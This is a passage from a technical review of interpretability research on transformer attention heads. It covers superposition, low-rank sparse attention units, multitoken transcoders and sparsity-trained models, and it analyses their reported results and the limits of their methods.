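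An attention score may also have no simple explanation when no relevant features are present. In the toy model that Franco and colleagues trained to respond to chosen pairs of features, a few singular components dominated the score only when at least one of those pairs was present. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses low-rank subspaces instead of single pairs, and reports that high attention scores arise when the features of a query and a key align within them. One subspace can cover a category of related features that would otherwise need a long list of rules.

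### Running the model on the description

A stricter test than predicting "active" or "inactive" is to replace the model's real values with the ones the description predicts and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for attention patterns in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They then replaced the real attention weights with the output of the best-fitting program.

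Replacing a quarter of the heads in this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16 per cent. Programs taken from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads replaced. Assessing the programs also requires a comparison with deleting the heads, because Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-fitting heads first, and many of those attend mainly to the first token. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone.

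The programs leave W_V and W_O in place, so they explain where heads attend but not what they move. The same kind of test would suit feature rules better than the binary test. Researchers could calculate each output feature using only the selected pairs, decode the result, pass it through W_O and measure the change in the model's loss. They would have to compare that change with the changes from deleting the head and from using the same number of random pairs.

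### Are 100 rules few?

For a single output feature, 100 rules use only about one in six million of the 604 million possible pairs. But with 100 rules for each of its 2,048 output features, a head would need 204,800 rules. The four weight matrices of a GPT-2 small head contain 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 numbers, so the list of rules would be about as long as the head's own parameters, although it might be easier to read.

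Grouping could shorten the list of rules considerably. One feature in layer 0 responds to texts about cars, and its top keys are "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck". "Sober" is a top query for all three, and "cruise" is one for both "vehicle" and "vehicles". A reader would probably count these pairs as one rule about vehicles and driving. If ten keys all combine with the same ten queries, they produce 100 rules, but two lists of ten are enough to describe them. Friedman and colleagues count pairs, so their figure of 100 may make some features look more complicated than they are.

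The count also mixes the two halves of attention. In the "If … then" table, five rules use only two keys, so they involve two entries of the OV transfer matrix. One hundred rules can involve anywhere from one to 100 source features, so we can't infer the number of source features from the number of rules.

The search limits the source features to 100 out of 24,576, or 0.4 per cent, before testing any rule. This limit is not evidence that the OV map is sparse, because the other 99.6 per cent may still supply much of the output feature's input through many small contributions. One could check this by computing the input from the selected source features alone, using the model's real attention weights, and comparing it with the full input on ordinary text.

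## Does attention divide into units that each move a single direction?

The feature rules in the last section describe one head at a time. If several heads carry out one behaviour together, and each also takes part in others, the natural units of an attention layer will not correspond to its heads. Two groups have therefore trained modules that imitate a whole attention layer with thousands of small parts, hoping that each part would perform a single transfer. In the module from a group at Fudan University, each part reads one direction and writes one. A group at Anthropic tried to measure how many directions a natural unit has, and its preliminary results show no typical number.

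### Five behaviours in two heads

The attention superposition hypothesis is that a layer carries out more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour over several heads. An attention unit is a single such behaviour, with its own attention pattern.

Anthropic published a toy model of this in January 2024. The setup has five true units, each with a fixed, random OV matrix. Every training example has random residual vectors at several positions and a random attention pattern for each unit. Most entries of the patterns and OV matrices are zero. The model has to reproduce the five units' combined output after a ReLU, using only two heads. It learns a 2×5 matrix M, which it uses to mix the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

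Multiplying this out shows what can go wrong. Together, the two heads apply the attention pattern of unit k with the OV matrix of unit l at strength

G_kl = Σ_h M_hk M_hl

where h runs over the two heads. Ideally, G would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each pattern moved only its own content. But G has rank two at most. Suppose the five columns of M have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle. Each unit then works at strength 1, but its pattern also moves the content of two other units at strength 0.31 and of the remaining two at −0.81. The heads look in the right place for one behaviour and move content that belongs to another.

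Anthropic reports that the geometry of the trained M's columns closely resembled that of the original toy model of superposition. Superposition tended not to appear when the OV matrices were dense instead of sparse. Sparsity plausibly helps because a mismatched term does less damage if it affects only a few entries of the output.

This setup makes superposition easier than in a real layer. The toy model is given the attention patterns and can add or subtract them freely. A real head has to compute one pattern through a softmax, whose weights are never negative.

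The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to heads with several functions, such as the successor head that also completes acronyms, and to dictionary features that draw on several heads at once. They also cite a study of GPT-2 in which attempts at interpretation failed for more than 90 per cent of the heads. That figure resembles the count described earlier, in which only 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had ten closely related features. A head that fails such a test may have several clear functions. Two heads that contribute to one feature might be duplicating each other, or sharing an attention pattern because one head has too few dimensions, and neither explanation requires the model to have more behaviours than heads.

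### A layer of one-dimensional units

He and colleagues' replacement for an attention layer is called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Its parts, which they call Lorsa heads and which are called units here to avoid confusion, work like attention heads with a width of one. A unit has a read vector w_v and a write vector w_o, and its activation at destination i is a single number:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

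The unit then writes z_i w_o. Its OV matrix, w_o w_vᵀ, has rank one. At each destination, Lorsa keeps only the K units with the largest activations and sums their outputs. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original attention layer's output on the same input. He et al. trained a Lorsa for every layer of two models, on samples from 800 million tokens per model.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
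|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Units share QK circuits to save parameters. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 units uses one set of query and key weights, so all 64 have the same attention pattern but differ in what they read and write.

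Without the selection step, a group of 64 rank-one heads that share an attention pattern would be an ordinary head of width 64, because their matrices add up to one OV matrix of rank 64. Lorsa is therefore close to an attention layer with eight times as many heads as the original, plus a rule that switches off most value dimensions at each token. He and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. An ordinary layer in Pythia-160M writes along 12 × 64 = 768 value dimensions at every token, while Lorsa writes along 64.

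The selection rule also determines a pair of directions when a head copies a plane, a case where singular value decomposition has no preferred pair. Rotating the value dimensions in a Lorsa group changes which units have the largest activations, and so changes the output. If most texts contain either the "plural" feature or the "French" feature but not both, a unit for each feature requires fewer active units per text than two units for mixtures of them. Lorsa's directions also don't have to be perpendicular.

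He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits too, but could not make them work. With the total number of parameters fixed, making QK circuits narrower than those of the original heads greatly increased the error, even though it allowed more circuits. Having fewer QK circuits than the original layer has heads was also harmful. The researchers suggest that some units need several dimensions to decide where to attend. For example, an induction unit may have to match many different "the previous token was X" features.

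### What the units move

One unit in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction for a single word. It reads from features for "you" and "your" and writes to a feature that makes the model output "you". The query features that most affect its attention represent the current token X, a word such as "with", "thank" or "do". The key features represent "the previous token was X" and "this token is 'you'". If "thank you" occurs early in a text and "thank" occurs again, the unit makes the model more likely to output "you". The unit is one diagonal entry of the ideal copying matrix from the section on copying heads, with its own read and write directions.

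The QK part of this description needs care because the unit shares its attention pattern with 63 others. He et al. identify the important query and key features by deleting each one and measuring how much the pattern changes, but only at positions where this unit is active. The list therefore describes how the circuit behaves on "you" but does not show that it treats "you" differently from other words.

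Other units in Pythia-160M perform induction on last names, abbreviations or Italian text. Some deal with Apple products, Russian words, or years of birth and death. One raises the probability of the next number in a sequence, another suppresses a repeated subject, and several attend almost entirely to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, some units attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction, from every later position in a passage. He and colleagues think these units keep the topic available for later predictions. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

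He et al. found six units in Llama-3.1-8B that move information about the two numbers in the prompt "36+62=" to the final position. They describe each unit by testing it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

| Number read | Layer | Active when the number |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | is from 27 to 43 |
| 36 | 16 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 36 | 16 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | ends in 2 |
| 62 | 15 | is from 55 to 99 |
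| 62 | 15 | is from 38 to 63 |

The first three conditions together leave only 36, since a number that meets both digit conditions must end in 6. The last three leave only 62. No unit moves "36" as a whole, and the model could reuse the same units for many other sums.

He and colleagues selected the units by how much removing them affected the answer, so the units matter to the prediction. The three conditions logically identify a number, but that doesn't establish that later layers combine them that way.

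These units are also less simple than the table suggests. The unit for a second number ending in 2 behaves differently with other operators. In subtraction it responds when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when the second number is 2. Other units respond in multiplication and division but not in addition. A unit can write one fixed direction under complicated conditions, because the attention pattern and the source features can both depend on the operator.

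To measure interpretability more systematically, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each Lorsa unit from eight texts that activated it strongly, then predict its behaviour on four more such texts and four random ones. They did the same for features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs, with dictionaries of the same size. They tested 100 units and 100 features in each of Pythia-160M's twelve layers, once for the tokens where each was active and once for the source positions it drew on. Lorsa did significantly better in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. At their 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so some layers probably differ, but neither method has a consistent advantage.

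Parity with autoencoders is a reasonable result, since Lorsa also gives each unit a single attention pattern, which lets a researcher ask which features produced that pattern. An autoencoder's attention-output feature can receive contributions from many heads, each with its own pattern.

### How many heads share a unit?

He and colleagues also traced each unit in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. They expressed the unit's output as a combination of the heads' outputs, averaged each head's contribution over more than a million tokens, and counted how many heads were needed to reach 90 per cent of the total.

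| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

The main text of the paper gives the share of units spread across several heads as about 25 per cent. The counts in the table, which come from the appendix, give a share of about half. The 25 per cent may refer only to units that need exactly two heads, or only to those that need three or more. The "you" unit needs exactly two, and is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

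Either figure is consistent with attention superposition, but training could also produce some of the spreading. Only 64 units can be active at a token, so if two heads often write similar things at the same time, covering both with one unit frees a place for another. This holds even if the two contributions are separate behaviours in the model.

Comparing ways of setting the QK weights gives some idea of how much the spreading matters. When He and colleagues started with the original model's QK weights and trained them, Lorsa left 11.2 per cent of the variance in the attention output unexplained. Starting from random weights left 11.3 per cent, and keeping the original weights fixed left 12.4 per cent. They conclude that Lorsa learns attention patterns that the original heads do not have. That seems right, but the improvement is small, and units that use only the original patterns do nearly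 as well.

### Error and unused units

The unexplained 11 per cent is a limitation. Lorsa's error is generally higher than that of a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, which is understandable because the autoencoder receives the output it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has to predict it from the input. The two methods also tend to fail on the same tokens, and He and colleagues find that their errors are correlated in direction. Attention outputs may contain something that neither method can express with a few directions, such as very rare features or dense components.

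Most of Lorsa's units are also inactive, so Pythia-160M has well under 6,000 active units per layer, though still far more than 12.

The group later traced part of this problem to the shape of attention outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions different parts of a model use. Their measure, effective rank, starts from the singular values of a large table of activations, divides each by their sum to get proportions p_k, and computes

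exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

Effective rank equals the number of dimensions when all singular values are equal, and falls towards 1 as one dominates. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39.1 per cent of directions were enough to recover 99 per cent of the loss caused by deleting the attention output, while MLP outputs needed 95.3 per cent.

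A unit that starts in a random direction may therefore point mostly into dimensions that the layer hardly uses, and never activate strongly enough to be selected. Wang and colleagues started each group of units from one original head, using that head's query and key weights and the subspaces it reads and writes. This sharply reduced the number of unused units and lowered the reconstruction error. They describe the link between low rank and unused units as a strong correlation but do not establish the mechanism.

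Repeating the count of heads per unit on these newer modules would be useful. If half the units still drew on several heads despite each starting from one, the case for attention superposition would be stronger.

The group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, which replace MLPs in a similar way. On a two-layer model, the combination recovered an induction circuit but little else, which He and colleagues attribute to the small model's limited abilities. The group then released a larger version for Alibaba's language model Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer and 64 active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents this version on a public website, which lists the query features, key features and feature pairs that contributed most to each unit's attention in a traced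 prompt. The group now counts QK heads and rank-one OV heads separately in its documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, which is more accurate than describing the architecture as thousands of independent heads.

### Letting the number of directions vary

Lorsa's units are all one-dimensional, so its results cannot show whether attention's natural units are too. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first tried a more flexible design, described in *Progress on Attention* (2025). Their "attention replacement layer" also imitates an attention layer with many heads, but the heads can have any rank, and a penalty encourages simple ones. They ask readers to treat all of this work as preliminary, like a few minutes of results at a lab meeting.

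The penalty for each head is

[nuc(W_QK) × nuc(W_OV)]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

Here W_QK is the head's QK matrix, and nuc is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If all the singular values are 1, the nuclear norm equals the rank, so the penalty's effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose a single head performs N unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which needs one QK dimension and one OV dimension. The head has a nuclear norm of N in both circuits, so its penalty is (N × N)^β = N^(2β). If the skip-trigrams are split across N heads, each head has a penalty of 1, for a total of N. Splitting therefore lowers the total penalty as long as β is above 1/2.

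Induction is different because all its OV dimensions need the same matching process. Suppose the matching takes N dimensions and the content takes M. One head has a penalty of N^β M^β. Splitting the content into M heads repeats the whole QK circuit in each head, for a total penalty of M N^β, which is larger when β is below 1. With β = 0.75 and both N and M equal to 16, the penalty is 64 for one head and 128 for 16 heads.

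| Behaviour | Penalty in one head | Penalty in 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate skip-trigrams | 64 | 16 |
| Induction with 16 content dimensions | 64 | 128 |

The penalty therefore groups transfers that share a reason for attending and separates those that don't. This is closer to the intuitive idea of a unit than fixing every unit at one dimension. The method still builds in a choice about when to group transfers, but training can determine how many dimensions each group has.

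Jermyn and colleagues found some heads for specific skip-trigrams and some that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Scaling to large numbers of heads was difficult, the design had many settings to choose, and they had no single measure for comparing versions. They suspect the training was at fault and think the approach could probably work. The experiment that would have measured the number of dimensions most directly has not yet given a clear result.

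### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues then moved to a simpler model that borrows its attention patterns from the original heads. A multitoken transcoder has three steps:

1. An encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, computes feature activations f_k(x_s) at every source position s.
2. Each feature has a list of weights a_kh, one for each original head h. These weights combine the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature, which moves its activation to the destination t.
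3. A decoder at the destination writes the feature's direction d_k, scaled by the amount that arrived.

In a formula, feature k contributes

d_k Σ_s (Σ_h a_kh A^h_ts) f_k(x_s)

where A^h_ts is head h's attention from t to s. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 at one source position and weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on two heads, which attend to that position with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Then 3 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2.04 arrives. Jermyn and colleagues call the list a head loading vector. It is a fixed property of the feature, unlike the head loadings in attribution graphs, which vary with the text.

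One extra pattern lets a feature stay at its own position, so the same model can also imitate an MLP. Training minimises the error in predicting either the attention output or the residual stream after the layer, plus a sparsity penalty on the source activations.

Each feature in the multitoken transcoder writes one direction, as in Lorsa. The transcoder applies its nonlinearity at the source, before anything moves, whereas Lorsa moves information first and then selects units at the destination. The transcoder's encoder can therefore filter out weak interference from other features at the source, which a real head cannot do with a linear map. As a result, the transcoder's features may be cleaner than the transfers that the heads implement.

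Jermyn and colleagues used 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer model and found many with clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another follows negative sentiment that a later phrase reverses, writing a positive amount before the reversal and a negative amount after it. Many features attend to the current token and subtract the previous one, a bit like an edge detector in image processing. The researchers do not know what purpose this subtraction serves. A combination of heads with OV matrices of opposite sign could produce it, though a single softmax pattern could not.

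To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Simple duplication would also produce a factor of two. If two heads moved the same information with different attention patterns, the restricted model would need two features wherever the flexible one needed one, even if neither head had any other function. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one behaviour can involve several heads. It is weaker evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that a layer implements more behaviours than it has heads. The many functions of individual heads described earlier are better evidence for that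 half.

The gap also looks larger than the one He and colleagues found in Lorsa, where fixing the QK weights raised unexplained variance by only 1.2 percentage points. The two results need not conflict, because Lorsa's comparison holds the number of active units constant and measures error, while the transcoder comparison holds error constant and counts active features. When each extra feature reduces error only slightly, removing a small increase in error can take many more features.

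### Are where and what connected?

One could separately describe where heads attend, with a list of attention patterns, and what they move, with a dictionary of contents. But if certain contents always move with certain patterns, a joint description would be shorter. Jermyn and colleagues call this pairing QK–OV coupling and tested for it in two ways.

The first test compared multitoken transcoder features with ordinary sparse autoencoder features, sending each autoencoder feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text. The transcoder features looked slightly cleaner. The comparison put autoencoder features at a disadvantage by limiting each to one head per text, but gave them an advantage by letting that head change between texts.

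The second, quantitative test used a sparse autoencoder to learn features without any training signal from the attention task. A separate decoder then learned to move each feature through one fixed head. When very few features were active and the error was high, this version did somewhat better than a one-head transcoder that chose its own features. In other cases it was comparable or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, and many attended broadly or had several unrelated functions.

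Jermyn and colleagues conclude that where a head attends and what it moves are probably coupled. But the transcoder may also have done better because it can use all its features for information that moves, while a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including anything the layer's heads never read. The transcoder would have this advantage even if the attention pattern carried no information about the content. Training an autoencoder only on the heads' value vectors could separate the two explanations, because these vectors exclude what the heads can't read but carry no information about attention weights.

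Coupling in this sense also doesn't require the same source feature to attract attention and supply the content. In the multiple-choice example from the last section, a "correct answer" feature attracts attention and a letter feature supplies the content. A joint unit could learn to move the letter when the "correct answer" feature is present, although a search that starts from the letter would miss this link. In Lorsa, He and colleagues found groups of units with the same attention pattern but no clear connection in meaning, which is weak evidence against coupling. However, Lorsa makes units share patterns to save parameters, so training may have grouped unrelated units because there were too few patterns for each to have its own.

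### Narrow and broad transfers

Units might naturally be either narrow or broad, since a skip-trigram needs to move only one direction but a head that copies any word needs to move many. In a multitoken transcoder, each feature can write only one direction, so a broad unit would appear as a large cluster of features with nearly the same head loading vector. Jermyn and colleagues therefore expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction and copying.

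Induction features clustered together and had large weights on known induction heads. Other clusters contained features for predicting delimiters, for induction in code, or for the current token's place in a sentence. But when the researchers sorted all the features with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small clusters, fewer medium ones, very few large ones, and no gap between narrow and broad. This pattern held when they varied the number of clusters by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest that attention behaviours form a continuum, from skip-trigrams, through behaviours that move several directions, to induction that copies large parts of the residual stream.

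Cluster size is an imperfect measure of how many directions a unit moves. Features with the same head loading vector have the same attention pattern on every text, but they may serve different functions. For example, head 10.2 of GPT-2 small both copies digits and completes web addresses. Features for these two functions would fall into one cluster if each relied on that head alone. The features in a cluster may also write overlapping directions, so 50 features could span far fewer than 50 dimensions.

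Dictionary training might also produce a power law by itself. A dictionary tends to learn more features for common material, splitting it into finer cases. Many things in text, including word frequencies, roughly follow power laws, so clusters for common behaviours would be large even if those behaviours moved few directions. The finding is evidence against two sharply separate populations, but weaker evidence for a particular spread of OV dimensions. One could check this by computing the effective rank of the write directions in each cluster.

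### Two layers at once

A unit could also span several layers, and a method applied to one layer at a time would split it. To look for such units, Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. They trained one autoencoder on each layer and a third on both layers' vectors joined together. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined, which they consider significant evidence for representations that cross layers.

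Half is about what one would expect if the same features were active in both layers. This is stronger evidence that the layers share content features than that they share transfers, because value vectors describe a source token before any attention takes place. If the token is "Anna", heads in both layers may read this from the residual stream, and the joint autoencoder can record it once instead of twice. The heads could still send it to different places for different reasons.

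The comparison also depends on how they combined the two single-layer errors, which they added and then divided by the square root of 2. If a normalised error is the squared error divided by the variance, and the two layers have equal variance, the sum should be divided by 2 instead, and their formula would overstate the separate autoencoders' error by about 41 per cent. Other ways of normalising would justify the square root, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

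They repeated the cluster analysis on the joint autoencoder, measuring each feature's loading on a head by the length of its decoder vector in that head. The cluster sizes again followed a power law. This makes it less likely that restricting the analysis to one layer had hidden separate narrow and broad populations, although the other problems with cluster size remain.

Attention patterns have been hard to divide into one-dimensional parts. In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild them from pairs of one-dimensional features, one for the query and one for the key, but could not match the original patterns well with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added. They suspect that one-dimensional QK features may be the wrong unit and have moved to higher-dimensional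 ones. Lorsa's use of full-width QK circuits is consistent with this suspicion.

### Found or imposed?

Any OV matrix of rank 64 can be written as a sum of 64 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. We therefore learn little from Lorsa's ability to imitate attention with one-dimensional units unless few of them are active at once. In Pythia-160M, 64 active units account for close to 90 per cent of the variance, so they do compress the 768 value dimensions.

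But a head with one broad transfer could give the same result. If its OV matrix copies everything it reads, and the source vector is a sum of ten features, the head's output is the same sum scaled by the attention weight. A Lorsa trained on this head would learn a unit for each feature, and few would be active at any token. The units would look specific and interpretable, but their sparsity would come from the residual stream, because the head treats every feature the same way.

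Something like this may explain the separate induction units for "you", last names and abbreviations. "You" is a reasonable feature, and its unit correctly describes what the layer does when that feature is present. But one induction mechanism that copies many features would produce the same list of units, so the list doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for "you". He and colleagues observe that units with a shared QK circuit often have related but distinct functions, as we would expect if they were parts of a broader transfer.

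The skip-trigram heads in the replacement layer are better evidence for natural one-dimensional units, because the penalty would have allowed wider ones. But there were only a few examples, and the method that found them never worked reliably. The arithmetic units are harder to judge. Three overlapping conditions on a number seem unlikely to come from a head that copies everything, but the model may already represent numbers by these conditions before attention moves them. He and colleagues found very similar conditions in sparse autoencoder features, which suggests that at least part of the structure comes from the features.

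Changing the size of the dictionary would help to distinguish the two cases. If a Lorsa with ten times as many units splits induction for last names into induction for Irish, Italian and Korean last names, and keeps splitting units as it grows, the number of units reflects the dictionary and not the layer. A natural unit should stay whole as the dictionary grows. Another test would compare units of width one, two, four and eight, with the number of parameters and the total number of active dimensions held fixed. If many transfers are broad, wider units should do better, because a group of directions that always share an attention pattern would need only one QK circuit. Jermyn and colleagues suggest a related design, a multitoken transcoder whose features vary in width, so that induction could occupy one wide feature and a skip-trigram a narrow one.

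## Does training a model to be sparse make its transfers sparse?

The methods above look for sparse parts in a model that is already trained. Researchers have also trained for sparsity in three places: the links between positions, the weights, and the connections between dictionary features. Only sparse weights have so far made a head's OV circuit sparse, and the resulting model is far less efficient than an ordinary one.

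| Objective | What training reduces | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Links between positions | How much each link moves |
| Sparse weights | Non-zero entries in every matrix, including W_V and W_O | How many positions a head reads |
| Sparse Jacobian | Effects of an MLP's input features on its output features | Attention |

### Fewer links between positions

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a trained model and fine-tune it with a gate on every link. A head's output at destination t becomes

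h_t = Σ_s G_ts A_ts W_OV x_s

where the gate G_ts is either 0 or 1. It is open with probability sigmoid(q_t · k_s), where q_t and k_s are the head's query and key vectors and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training then solves

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

with τ set close to the original model's loss. A multiplier on the loss adjusts itself during training. While the loss is below τ the multiplier shrinks, so the pressure to close gates grows until predictions start to suffer.

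| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, so they lost only a little accuracy. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links per head, counting each token's link to itself. If the percentage refers to these links, a GPT-2 head keeps four or five of them. Across all 144 heads, that still gives each token about ten incoming links.

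The circuits for particular tasks shrank too. In one test, GPT-2 small reads a string of letters, then most of the same string again, and has to supply the next letter. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by their individual effects and counted how many were needed to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right letter. The count fell from 61 heads in the original model to nine in the sparse one, and most of those nine looked like induction heads. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Testing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of heads that can compensate for one another, so the original model's smallest circuit may well have fewer than 61.

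Attention to the first token also fell. In the original GPT-2 small, the share of attention on this token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it drops sharply after layer 2 and is close to zero from layer 5 on. The gates probably explain much of this difference. Softmax weights must sum to one, so an ordinary head with nothing useful to move must still attend somewhere, whereas a gated head can close every link and write nothing.

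The gates also give a head a fixed threshold, which feature rules assume and ordinary heads lack. A gate is more likely to be open than closed exactly when the query and key have a positive dot product. A list of skip-trigram rules over features might therefore describe these models better than it describes ordinary ones. The softmax still runs over all positions, though, so a closed position can slightly reduce the weight on an open one.

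### What each link carries

Nothing in this objective makes W_OV sparse. An open link moves all of W_OV x_s, and the penalty is the same whether that vector contains one useful feature or fifty. The model may even minimize the objective by gathering many features at one position and moving them together, which would make each transfer denser. Draye and colleagues measured links and heads, not OV matrices, so we don't know whether this happens.

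Fewer links do reduce one kind of interference. When a head averages over many positions, the features at all of them contribute stray weights to the same output, whereas with one open link, only the features at the linked position contribute them.

The clearest gain at the feature level is in identifying which heads carry a connection. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of several MLPs, on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 small. To account for 90 per cent of an edge between two features, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. For the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original. All five read from the position of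 "large" and write at the last token.

These figures depend on the transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model in which cross-layer transcoders reproduced the behaviour of a circuit with several steps but wrongly explained it as a sum of single steps. The same kind of error could produce the result that five heads work in parallel, but the smaller number of open links doesn't depend on any transcoder.

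### Most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network, including queries, keys and values.

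Training a transformer to have sparse weights gives its residual stream a privileged basis, which an ordinary transformer lacks, because rotating the stream would fill the matrices with non-zero weights, which the training prevents. The individual entries of the stream, called channels, can therefore take the place of dictionary features, and W_OV is itself the transfer matrix.

Most of the models have 2,048 residual channels and heads of width 16. If each of a head's 16 value channels reads from four residual channels and writes to four, W_OV has at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 non-zero entries out of 4.2 million. Such a matrix satisfies the rank limit because the head moves only a small set of channels and ignores the rest.

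### Closing a quotation mark

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening token is `("` or `('`, and the model has to predict the matching `")` or `')`. The circuit that does this has two steps.

First, the earliest MLP writes to two residual channels. Channel 985 is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects a quotation mark of either kind. Channel 460 is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign distinguishes double quotes from single quotes.

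Then a single attention head in layer 10 moves the type. Its key reads the detector in channel 985, and its value reads the type in channel 460. The query at the last token is a positive constant. To see the effect, use invented numbers: a query of 2, a detector value of 3 at the opening token, and zero at nine other tokens. Ignoring scale factors, the opening token's score is 6, and its attention weight is

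e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) = 403 / 412 = 0.98

If a double quotation mark is represented as +1 and a single one as −1, the head moves +0.98 or −0.98 to the end of the string. The output weights turn a positive number into `")` and a negative one into `')`.

The head uses one value channel here, so the transfer has rank one, and it has two ends, like the position signal in GPT-2 small's inhibition heads. The assumption behind Friedman and colleagues' search fails here, because the detector attracts the attention and the type channel supplies the content.

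The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two MLP neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, so a reader could plausibly find the circuit from the weights alone. The description isn't quite exact outside the task. Holding the query constant on all the training text raises the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.000147, so about 18 per cent of the query's effect comes from variation that the description leaves out.

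Other circuits are less isolated from the rest of the network. One determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" value over the whole context and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth, and another head then compares this depth with a threshold. The channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task. They examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple.

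The bracket head also shows that the first two objectives can conflict. It moves one number, which takes few weights, but it reads that number from every earlier position. A penalty on links would be larger for this head than for almost any other in the model.

### What the zeros cost

Making the weights sparser without changing the total number of parameters produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of the difference is because graphics processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros.

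Averaged over 20 tasks, pruning the sparse model gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning a dense model with the same loss. This comparison favours the sparse model because it counts both circuits in neurons and channels, and a dense model's residual channels have no special meaning. Counting dictionary features instead might narrow the gap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the general finding with a different test. It reports that a substantial fraction of individual non-zero weights can be explained, far more than in dense models.

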